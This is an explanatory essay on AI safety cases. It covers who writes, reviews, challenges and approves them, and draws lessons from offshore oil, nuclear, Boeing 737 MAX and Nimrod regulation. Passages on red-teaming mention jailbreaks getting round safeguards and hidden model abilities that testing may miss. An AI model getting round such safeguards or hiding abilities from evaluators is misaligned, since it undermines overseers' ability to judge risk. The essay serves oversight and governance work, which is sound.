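# Who Writes and Who Assesses AI Safety Cases: Developers, Independent Evaluators, Regulators and Industry Bodies

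## Who writes a safety case, who checks it and who decides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies there used to show safety by following fixed design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether this made anyone examine the whole system for dangers. Nuclear operators, railways, defence ministries and makers of self-driving cars have since adopted safety cases. Researchers, governments and AI companies are now working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, usually writes the safety case. A company board or regulator that relies on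 it needs to know who else has checked it, and on what terms.

Every safety case has claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. For example, a developer might claim that a certain AI model gives a novice no substantial help in making a biological weapon. The evidence might be the model's low score on a set of laboratory questions. The argument explains why a model that fails those questions would also give a real novice no substantial help, which test results alone don't show. Buhl and colleagues add the objective (how safe is safe enough) and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Their example objective limits the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to one in ten million per year.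 The scope might cover access through the developer's own servers with named safeguards switched on, and exclude publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) have developers provide the case and evaluators assess it. An evaluator could be "a regulatory body" or "an industry committee". A regulator may be able to refuse permission, while a committee set up by companies has whatever authority they grant it. Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it (typically an independent third party, such as an auditor), and a decision-maker uses the result to approve or stop a deployment. A regulator sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision. The whole process can also stay inside the company, with one team writing the case, another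 reviewing it and senior management deciding.

### One claim through five tasks

Clymer and colleagues also want outsiders to argue against the safety case and auditors to keep monitoring after release. That makes five tasks: writing, checking, challenging, deciding and monitoring. Laws and contracts determine who is liable when a claim proves false, but the nature of each task suggests who should be responsible for it.

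For the biological claim, the developer writing the case starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists ways a novice could use the model, such as asking a chatbot for a detailed recipe. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, such as answering questions about weapon development, that a model would have to be able to do to give real help. The developer then trains the model on worked examples of those tasks, to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting misses, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the training would have exposed a hidden ability, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. They judged it already practical but expected it to stop working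 as models improved. A developer whose model can do the tasks must argue instead that safeguards keep the help from reaching the novice. If the claim proves false, the developer is responsible for releasing the system and for anything it knew and left out.

An evaluator starts from the safety case, checks whether the smaller claims together establish the main one and whether the evidence supports each of them, and repeats some of the tests. Here it might object that a written quiz gives little evidence of how much a model could help a novice whose main difficulty is finding the mistake in a failed experiment. The evaluator is responsible for its own judgement, including any bad inference it accepted and any doubtful result it could have reproduced but did not. It can hardly be held responsible for records the developer withheld, but it should say which records it never saw.

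A challenger starts from the system and looks for ways to make it fail, including ways the safety case never mentions. It might find software that raises the model's score when wrapped around it, or a route to a weapon missing from the red team's list. Its findings can go into a risk case, a structured argument that the system is dangerous. The challenger is responsible for how hard and how well it searched. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the attackers had only two days and the public version of the model.

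A board or regulator has to decide how much risk to accept, which no test can determine. To do so, it needs to know how much confidence the safety case deserves and where the main remaining doubts lie, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out. It remains responsible for the decision even if an evaluator's report is favourable. If an evaluator reports that nobody has tested how much the model helps with laboratory troubleshooting, and the board releases the model anyway, the board is responsible for that choice.

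A safety case's claim can stop being true after release, because users find new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and build better tools around the model. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer compare how often its refusals actually succeed with the rate the safety case assumed, and decide in advance which events require a rewrite. Clymer and colleagues prefer outside auditors who can revoke a certificate. Whoever does the monitoring is responsible for the delay between a warning sign and a response. The response also has to be possible, and a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

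### Why the developer writes it, and why that is not enough

The developer knows the most about its system because it has the training records, the failed tests and the people who understand them. Buhl and colleagues note that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even where the law requires sharing. A regulator that wrote detailed rules instead of asking the developer for a safety case would have less information, and could lock in practices that soon went out of date.

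The burden of proof is another reason for the party that wants to release a system to write its safety case. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. If that party has to find those reasons, a regulator does not have to prove danger with data that it lacks.

But the developer, who can best see the system's weaknesses, also gains from its release and chooses the tests, the scope and the line of argument. Even honest people tend to notice supporting evidence more readily when they set out to show that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues consider it a core lesson from the older industries that error and confirmation bias can badly distort safety cases unless a capable body reviews them. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they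 do.

The method is young in AI as well. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible, partly because researchers do not know how far they can trust tests of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases about alignment, meaning whether a model reliably behaves as intended, and reports that none of it had gone through formal peer review. Customers who build products on a model could use the developer's safety case in a safety argument of their own, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers do not make such documents available to them.

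### How much a second check is worth

How much an evaluator's check adds depends on whether the evaluator tends to miss the same hazards as the developer. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and the developer misses 20 of them while the evaluator misses 30. If their mistakes are independent, the evaluator misses 30% of the developer's 20, so 6 hazards get past both. If the evaluator tends to overlook the same things as the developer, and misses 80% of those 20, then 16 get past both.

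In the second case, the evaluator still misses 30 hazards in 100, but the developer also missed 16 of those. The evaluator therefore reduces the number of undetected hazards from 20 to 16. If its misses were independent of the developer's, it would reduce the number to 6. Even an evaluator that missed 60% of all hazards would leave only 12 undetected if its misses were independent of the developer's.

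Statistical independence of this kind is different from institutional independence, which means freedom from the developer's influence, but the two are connected. An evaluator that can only rerun the developer's questions, on the version of the model that the developer supplies, will probably miss what the developer missed. If an evaluator finds a hazard but does not report it for fear of losing a client, the effect is the same as if it had missed the hazard. However, institutional independence does not guarantee statistical independence. Two groups who trained in the same places and use the same tests can miss the same problems even if they have no financial ties.

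### Five dimensions of independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement in choosing methods and interpreting results, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. A developer can influence an evaluator through the evaluator's appointment, funding, access, staff and publications, and an evaluator may be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

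A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts this as a risk even when the evaluator is an outside firm, and proposes giving early model access to auditors the developer did not select. A New York City Council proposal on automated hiring tools called for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) observes, did not make clear how to select or vet that auditor.

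*Outsider Oversight* illustrates the financial conflict of interest with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that took both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and feared losing a very lucrative client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would bar auditors from holding a direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. As a compromise, it would forbid direct shareholdings only for lead auditors and require disclosure from everyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also rules out any payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator that relies on fixed fees from a single developer could satisfy all of these rules and still worry about losing next year's contract.

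Which claims an evaluator can check depends on its access to the model. With only the public version, it can test whether the safeguards stop a novice, but it cannot tell what the model would do without them, so it cannot check an inability argument. Under AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, evaluators should at least be able to make open-ended queries to the model, with enough computing power and time for a thorough job, and ideally have access to its internal workings. Developers decide who gets this access. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, to see the same information as employees doing similar risk work, and want the developer to explain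 any request it refuses.

Even if the contract doesn't change, evaluators can lose their impartiality because they hope for a job at the developer or come to like the people there. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosure of personal and financial ties, a waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed, and rotation of evaluators between reviews. Rotation removes people who know a company's systems, and there is little evidence that it helps. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of financial auditing that found few benefits from rotating audit partners, apart from a rise in corrected accounts in the first two years after a change.

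A developer can best justify interfering with an evaluation at the publication stage, because a report that explained exactly how a novice got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore accept a narrow redaction right, which lets the developer require by contract that specified information be removed from the report. The evaluator keeps editorial control, so the developer cannot remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. The evaluator also tells readers whether the missing material bears on the conclusions.

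### Three institutional difficulties

Buhl and colleagues name three difficulties in organising all this, one of which is setting up the review structure. A company has to assign writing, reviewing and stress-testing to different parts of the organisation and make sure each has a reason to do its job properly. A government has to appoint or create a body that can receive commercially secret documents and store them safely, and it needs some check on that body, such as appeals or regular audits.

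Finding capable reviewers is harder than assigning roles. Good reviewers understand both frontier models and risk assessment, and they need time, access to the model and the power to demand information. Inside a company, it is hard to combine these qualities with independence. An ethics board is further removed from the product than the safety team, but it has less time and less practical experience with the models. Regulators may have to pay more than their usual salaries to attract qualified reviewers. Buhl and colleagues warn that decision-makers should be wary of relying on safety cases until the reviewers are good enough.

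The last difficulty is how to include third parties, who could supply evidence for the case, advise the reviewer on particular questions, or review the whole document. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a goal for a mature system and would not delay safety cases until it is met. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, is more reserved. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) has internal teams assess the risks, while outsiders may, "where appropriate", help confirm claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. Practice has stayed closer to the Forum's approach. Charnock and colleagues found in 2026 that most outside evaluators had tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Such tests can supply evidence for a safety case, but they do not require anyone outside the company to read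 the argument.

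## Regulators that assess safety cases: offshore oil, nuclear power and aircraft

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that gas had leaked from a pump that should not have been started. Workers had removed its safety valve for a check and put a metal disc in its place. According to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, the next shift did not know the valve was missing, because of failures in the handover and in the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that shows which equipment is out of service.

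Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults. In Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, explains Cullen's view that the existing system gave too little weight to how the operator, Occidental, managed safety. The permit-to-work system had already broken down in an earlier accident, and a court had fined the company for it. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that the energy department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60. The two men were probably counting different people, but Wakeham admitted that the department had struggled to compete for people with the right skills, and had raised inspectors' pay by 23%.

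Above all, Cullen proposed that every operator write a safety case for each installation, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. He also wanted a single regulator, inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety authority. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations on the day it published them, and HSE set up an offshore division in April 1991, as Barrell (1992) recounts. The first safety case regulations followed in 1992.

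### How the offshore system works

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), require the operator of a new production platform to send the regulator an outline of the design, early enough to change it in response to any comments the regulator makes within three months. The operator then writes the safety case, which has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and serious each one is, and chosen suitable measures to control it. The case also has to show that the company's management system will keep its staff and contractors within the law.

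The operator sends the case to the regulator at least six months before it plans to start, and may not start until the regulator accepts it. The regulator is HSE acting jointly with a government minister, an arrangement now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. A case manager divides the document among specialists. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, inspectors in the 1990s first screened a case for missing information, then assessed it topic by topic and sent the operator an "issue note" about anything that might prevent acceptance. They settled most questions by discussion, so they were more likely to return a weak case for revision than to reject it.

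Once the regulator has accepted the case, the operator commits an offence if it does not follow the safety procedures in the case. Someone who departed from the case has a defence if following it would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise it. For a material change to the installation, the operator must revise the case and have it accepted again. The operator must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. If the regulator orders a revision and finds the result unacceptable, it can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating until the suspension ends.

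A similar rule for AI would depend heavily on the meaning of "material change". An offshore platform's main structure may stay the same for decades, while an AI developer may change a model's safeguards every few weeks. If every change needed acceptance and the regulator took three months to decide, as it may offshore, the developer would have a reason to leave known weaknesses in place. If no changes needed acceptance, the accepted safety case would soon be out of date.

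### What acceptance certifies

Acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe", according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors on an earlier version of the rules. Inspectors decide whether the operator has made a reasoned case for health and safety. They check for the required facts and for signs that the operator is breaking the law without a plan to put it right. They also judge whether each demonstration is adequate. A case fails if, for example, the operator's search for hazards was so poor that its later decisions have no sound basis, or if the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

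In British safety law, "reasonably" means that a company must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The operator therefore cannot stop at a fixed level of risk if it could easily lower the risk further. To "demonstrate" that it has met this standard, the operator must show that it has but need not prove it. Under the guidance, inspectors should use professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny.

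HSE also accepts safety cases without verifying them. Its inspectors rely on what the operator has written, which is why HSE treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence. Inspectors can visit the platform later and compare it with the document. A company that told the public its system was safe because the regulator had accepted its safety case would be overstating the regulator's decision.

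HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, published in 2006, sets out 36 principles, so operators can see in advance what inspectors will look for. For example, the safety case must contain the main argument itself, not refer to another document for it. The operator must also explain how it dealt with uncertainty in its estimates and how it consulted the workforce's safety representatives. That consultation gives workers, whose lives are at risk in a fire, a chance to object, although they have no veto.

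### The people who check the equipment

The regulator assesses a document, so someone else has to check the pumps, valves and fire detectors. The operator must set up a verification scheme, in which an "independent and competent person", the verifier, examines the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. The verifier reads designs and certificates, watches work in progress, tests equipment where appropriate and recommends repairs. Verification begins before the design is complete and continues for as long as the installation exists.

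The legal definition of independence requires that verifiers not examine anything for which they have been responsible, and that they be far enough from the management that was responsible to stay objective. It does not mention money. The operator sets the criteria for choosing the verifier and can pay its fees, and the verifier reports to the operator. Of the five dimensions of independence, the rules deal closely with staff and with access, since the operator has to give the verifier the information and authority to do the work. They deal much less with appointment and payment.

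The operator can overrule the verifier, but it must record any reservation the verifier has about the scheme or the list of critical equipment. When it submits the safety case, it must include a statement, made after considering the verifier's reports and reservations, that the equipment is or will be suitable. It must keep those records, and inspectors can use them to check whether the operator left a warning unanswered.

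HSE tells its inspectors that the verifier has no duties under the safety case regulations, so they take action against the operator if the verification is poor. An operator on trial for a failing in its verification scheme can argue that somebody outside the company was at fault, but it must also prove that it took all reasonable precautions and was as diligent as it could be, and hiring a reputable firm would not be enough to prove this.

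### Nuclear power: assessment inside and outside the company

British nuclear operators need a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Most licence conditions set goals. ONR leaves the licensee to work out the details and holds it responsible for safety. A nuclear safety case goes through more internal review than an offshore one before the regulator reads it.

Licensees use what the industry calls independent nuclear safety assessment. Specialists who did not write the case, and who report to different managers, review its argument and evidence and challenge the people who wrote it. The licensee employs these specialists or pays them as contractors, so they are independent of the project but not of the company. They may know the plant better than an outsider would, and they can raise objections before design changes become expensive. Their weakness is that the chief executive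 responsible for their careers may also be responsible for the delay they cause.

Licence Condition 13 also requires the licensee to have a nuclear safety committee and to refer certain matters to it for advice. ONR expects the committee to take an independent view of nuclear safety across the whole organisation, and some of its members normally come from outside the company. The committee cannot stop a project, but a licensee that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR and give its reasons. An AI company could adopt the same rule without giving its advisers a veto, but it would need a regulator to report to. American nuclear operators also review one another's plants.

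ONR's specialists then assess the safety case against ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles. Because the case for a reactor can run to many thousands of pages, they read a sample, concentrating on the parts where a mistake would matter most or where the design is new, and look further if they find problems. Sampling is more likely to reveal general carelessness than a single error in a section they did not choose.

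The principles set numerical targets for the total yearly chance of accidents at a site that could eventually kill 100 people or more. ONR's upper level is one in 100,000, and its lower level is one in ten million. Inspectors expect a new plant to be below the upper level. They need not press for further improvement once the risk is below the lower level, although the licensee must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. Buhl and colleagues used the same lower figure in their example for AI, but for events with ten times as many deaths. Nuclear engineers can support such an estimate with failure rates for pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records for most of the ways a model might cause mass deaths.

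The licensee categorizes each proposed modification by the possible consequences of bad design or workmanship, and the category determines how much review the change receives. A colleague's check may be enough for a minor change. A change that could lead to a serious release of radiation goes through independent assessment and then to the safety committee, and it needs ONR's agreement before work begins. Because the licensee chooses the category, ONR has to watch for changes placed in too low a category.

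The same principle applies to whole sites. ONR places each site under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention, and it can relax its demands as the danger falls. It recently withdrew 98 regulatory specifications, which are formal requirements under the licences, from former Magnox power stations that are being dismantled. This saved time and money for both ONR and the licensee.

This work takes a large staff, and ONR employs more than 600 people. It recovers nearly all of its costs from the companies it regulates, mostly by charging for the time its inspectors spend on them. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* describes a new time-recording system and more accurate forecasts for the companies that pay. Like a private evaluator, ONR gets its money from the industry, but a licensee cannot move to a more lenient regulator or refuse to pay.

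ONR also depends on the government department that sponsors it. On 1 August 2026 its sponsor changed from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, a decision ONR (2026) reported in July. Cullen had moved offshore safety in the opposite direction, out of an energy department, though not because of a conflict of interest. Wakeham told Parliament that the inquiry had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. ONR remains a separate body in law, but its new sponsor, unlike the old one, is also responsible for getting nuclear power stations built.

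### The Boeing 737 MAX: assessment by the manufacturer's employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs mainly by checking them against detailed rules, and does not ask for an overall safety case. But manufacturers write safety assessments of particular systems, and the FAA has to decide who reviews them. The law has long allowed it to delegate this work to private individuals. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf.

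Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported directly to the agency. Under the new arrangement, Boeing managers chose and supervised the unit's members. Developers are usually asked to write safety cases because they know the system best. That is also true of Boeing's engineers, but the FAA used it to justify having them check the company's work as well as do it.

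Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off. During development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at a time from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about this extension.

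An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about the MCAS software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had spread the information across several documents without describing the whole function in one place. A single safety case for MCAS would have had to state how far the software could move the tail and what would happen if its sensor failed, but it would not have helped a reviewer who received an out-of-date version.

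The panel also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. The final report of the House of Representatives transportation committee, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the unit members who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The report also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no record that any of them had told the agency.

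Delegation was not the only problem. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, so keeping more of the work inside the agency might not have led to a different decision. But FAA engineers do not depend on Boeing for their salaries. The engineers in Boeing's unit in effect worked for both Boeing and the FAA, and only Boeing could promote or dismiss them.

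Congress kept the scheme when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act required the FAA to approve new members of a company's unit and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the members' work for the agency. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

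An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. Congress had changed who approved the evaluators, but Boeing still employed them, and the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

### Whether safety case regimes reduce accidents

The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in the foreword to its 2006 principles that the management of offshore risks had improved substantially, that the number of incidents had fallen, and that the safety case regulations had played a significant part. He was describing a system that his own division ran, and he gave no estimate of how much of the fall the regulations had caused.

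It would have been hard to work out whether the safety case regulations reduced accidents, because they arrived along with a new regulator and more inspectors. The government had also brought in rules on emergency shutdown valves and elected safety committees on the platforms. Any of these changes could have reduced accidents, as could better equipment or the fear that followed Piper Alpha. The regulations covered every British operator, so there was no group of platforms without safety cases for comparison. HSE (1995) commissioned an early evaluation, based on five studies, three of them by outside research organisations. It appeared in the year in which operating without an accepted safety case became an offence for existing installations, which was much too soon to detect any effect on rare disasters.

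Even 20 years without a disaster can be weak evidence that new rules have made an industry safer. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and new rules halve the rate. If disasters happen independently of one another, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number per year. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is then about 37% under the old rules and 61% under the new ones, so the industry could easily go that long without one even if the rules had done nothing. Researchers can count smaller events such as gas leaks, which are much more common, but a company that gets better at preventing leaks has not necessarily got better at preventing explosions.

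Buhl and colleagues cite critics who argue that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Practitioners in Britain have complained that writing them has become a box-ticking exercise for the regulator's benefit. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, for example, had a safety case when one caught fire and crashed in 2006. Commercial aviation achieved a very low accident rate mainly through detailed rules and careful investigation of crashes, which suggests that an industry can become safe without basing its regulation on safety cases.

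The best support for the offshore system is therefore the Cullen inquiry's account of how one disaster happened. Occidental's managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the inspectors had not examined how those managers ran it. A safety case requires managers to set out their reasons for believing a platform is safe, which inspectors can then examine. This could plausibly prevent a similar failure, though nobody has measured how often it works. It also depends on inspectors who have the time and skill to find flaws in an argument, and in 1990 the government was having trouble recruiting them.

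## The Nimrod crash and the proposal for a rival risk case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which was finished 18 months before the crash and endorsed by an outside company. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated why nobody had dealt with the danger and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

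The fire started in a compartment next to a fuel tank, where pipes as hot as 400 degrees ran close to the fuel system. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run onto a hot duct. Engineers had created the hazard in stages, fitting one duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The compartment had no automatic extinguisher, and the crew could not reach it in flight.

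### How three organisations produced the safety case

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001, continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team was the customer, carried out the third phase and decided whether to accept the risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

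Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides the blame among all three. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not tell the customer how much they had left undone.

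The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge without proper supervision. It signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. It then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Few of the aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew that a safety case existed.

QinetiQ never made its role clear. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important handover meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions there. It later endorsed BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

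Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry was also cutting costs. *The Nimrod Review* describes a target for the organisation responsible for supporting the aircraft to reduce its output costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave held eight managers primarily responsible for the failures in the safety case: three at BAE, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ. He also criticised two senior figures who had presided over the cuts.

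### What the companies said in reply

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) admits failings in how the company applied its own procedures, accepts full responsibility for them and apologises. Failing to follow procedures is a lesser fault than deliberately withholding information from a customer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes a BAE statement objecting that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined".

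BAE was right that the physical evidence was limited. Enemy forces nearby had cut short the search of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave listed three possible sources of the fuel, but he had no doubt that the hot duct had ignited it. Uncertainty about the fuel's source cannot explain why BAE handed over a safety case without having assessed the duct hazard.

QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* notes that a QinetiQ news release did not mention the report.

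### Why a separate company was not enough

QinetiQ was more independent of BAE than Boeing's in-house unit was of Boeing, because its customer was the project team and BAE could not drop it for being difficult. But nobody had defined its job. Haddon-Cave found that the project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ had not asked whether it was supposed to be one. QinetiQ also relied for business on the project team, which regarded the exercise as a formality.

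BAE concealed information from QinetiQ, but QinetiQ could still have read the reports. Haddon-Cave blamed QinetiQ's staff for being unprepared and did not suggest that they were loyal to BAE. Without publication, QinetiQ's approval never reached people who could have disputed it, such as maintenance engineers who knew about fuel leaks.

An evaluator who is free to object can therefore still fail to look for problems. An evaluator who reads nothing catches none of the hazards the developer missed, and may do harm if the customer reads less carefully, believing someone else has checked. One safeguard would be to require evaluators to state which documents they read, which tests they repeated and how many hazards were still open when they signed.

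The London Review of Books points out that Haddon-Cave's inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and had some staff on secondment from the ministry. Formally, he was closer to the ministry than QinetiQ was to BAE, but he still criticised the ministry severely in public because he had a clear task and read the documents.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the task itself is partly at fault, because engineers who are asked to prove that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues take up her other point, that safety cases often leave out important considerations and evaluators may not notice the gaps. For example, an evaluator could check every step of an argument about whether a chatbot would write out a recipe for a weapon, yet not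 consider that a novice might upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong.

Haddon-Cave had made a similar complaint. He wrote that safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. He was wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which a main claim at the top, usually that the system is safe, branches down through smaller claims to the evidence. He had seen diagrams that were yards long, which made them look more convincing than they were.

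The Nimrod crash supports only part of Leveson's argument. The people involved did assume that the aircraft was safe, and they did overlook the lack of an extinguisher. But BAE had put the duct hazard on its list, so QinetiQ could have found it by reading the list and asking about the open entries, without having to think of a hazard that BAE had missed.

Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, had written his own list of ways safety cases go wrong, but he defended the method. In slides for a talk, Kelly (2011) pointed out that completeness is hard to judge when the evidence is scattered and the arguments are implicit. A regulator who had only test reports and no written argument would find it even harder to notice what was missing. Kelly also thought that a safety case needs one person skilled at building it and another skilled at attacking it, and that organisations too often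 lack the second.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. In his 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" and agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that a case should claim the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. To support the more modest claim, an author has to list the risks and say which ones still need work.

Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case was done badly and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the crash. Defenders of safety cases can say the same, but this explanation can excuse any failure. A regulator also needs to know how often ordinary organisations, short of money and time, write competent safety cases. Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard evidence that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A senior railway inspector told him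 that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective.

Some of these faults continued after the Nimrod inquiry. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that a safety case was all too often just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors still includes an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case, so regulators evidently regard them as a continuing danger. However, the Nimrod also flew for more than 30 years before the ministry required safety cases, and nobody dealt with the duct during that time.

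### A second document, written by opponents

Haddon-Cave recommended replacing the safety case with a "Risk Case". The new name was meant to remind the people writing it that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted one short document for each type of aircraft. The armed forces and their regulator would write it themselves instead of paying industry to do so, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major part in it. The military kept the old name, although the Military Aviation Authority now makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks.

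Clymer and colleagues reused the name for a different purpose, in a process they describe as putting AI systems "on trial". In their proposal, the developer still writes a safety case, and a group of outside experts writes a risk case against it. The two sides answer each other several times, partly in person, and the evaluators decide after considering both documents.

Suppose the developer argues that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon because the model fails a test on laboratory work. The opponents reply that the model passes once they connect it to a program that searches scientific papers. The developer answers that a novice could not build such a program, and the opponents produce one that anybody can download. The evaluators now know that the claim depends on what tools the public can get, and they might not have learned this from the safety case alone.

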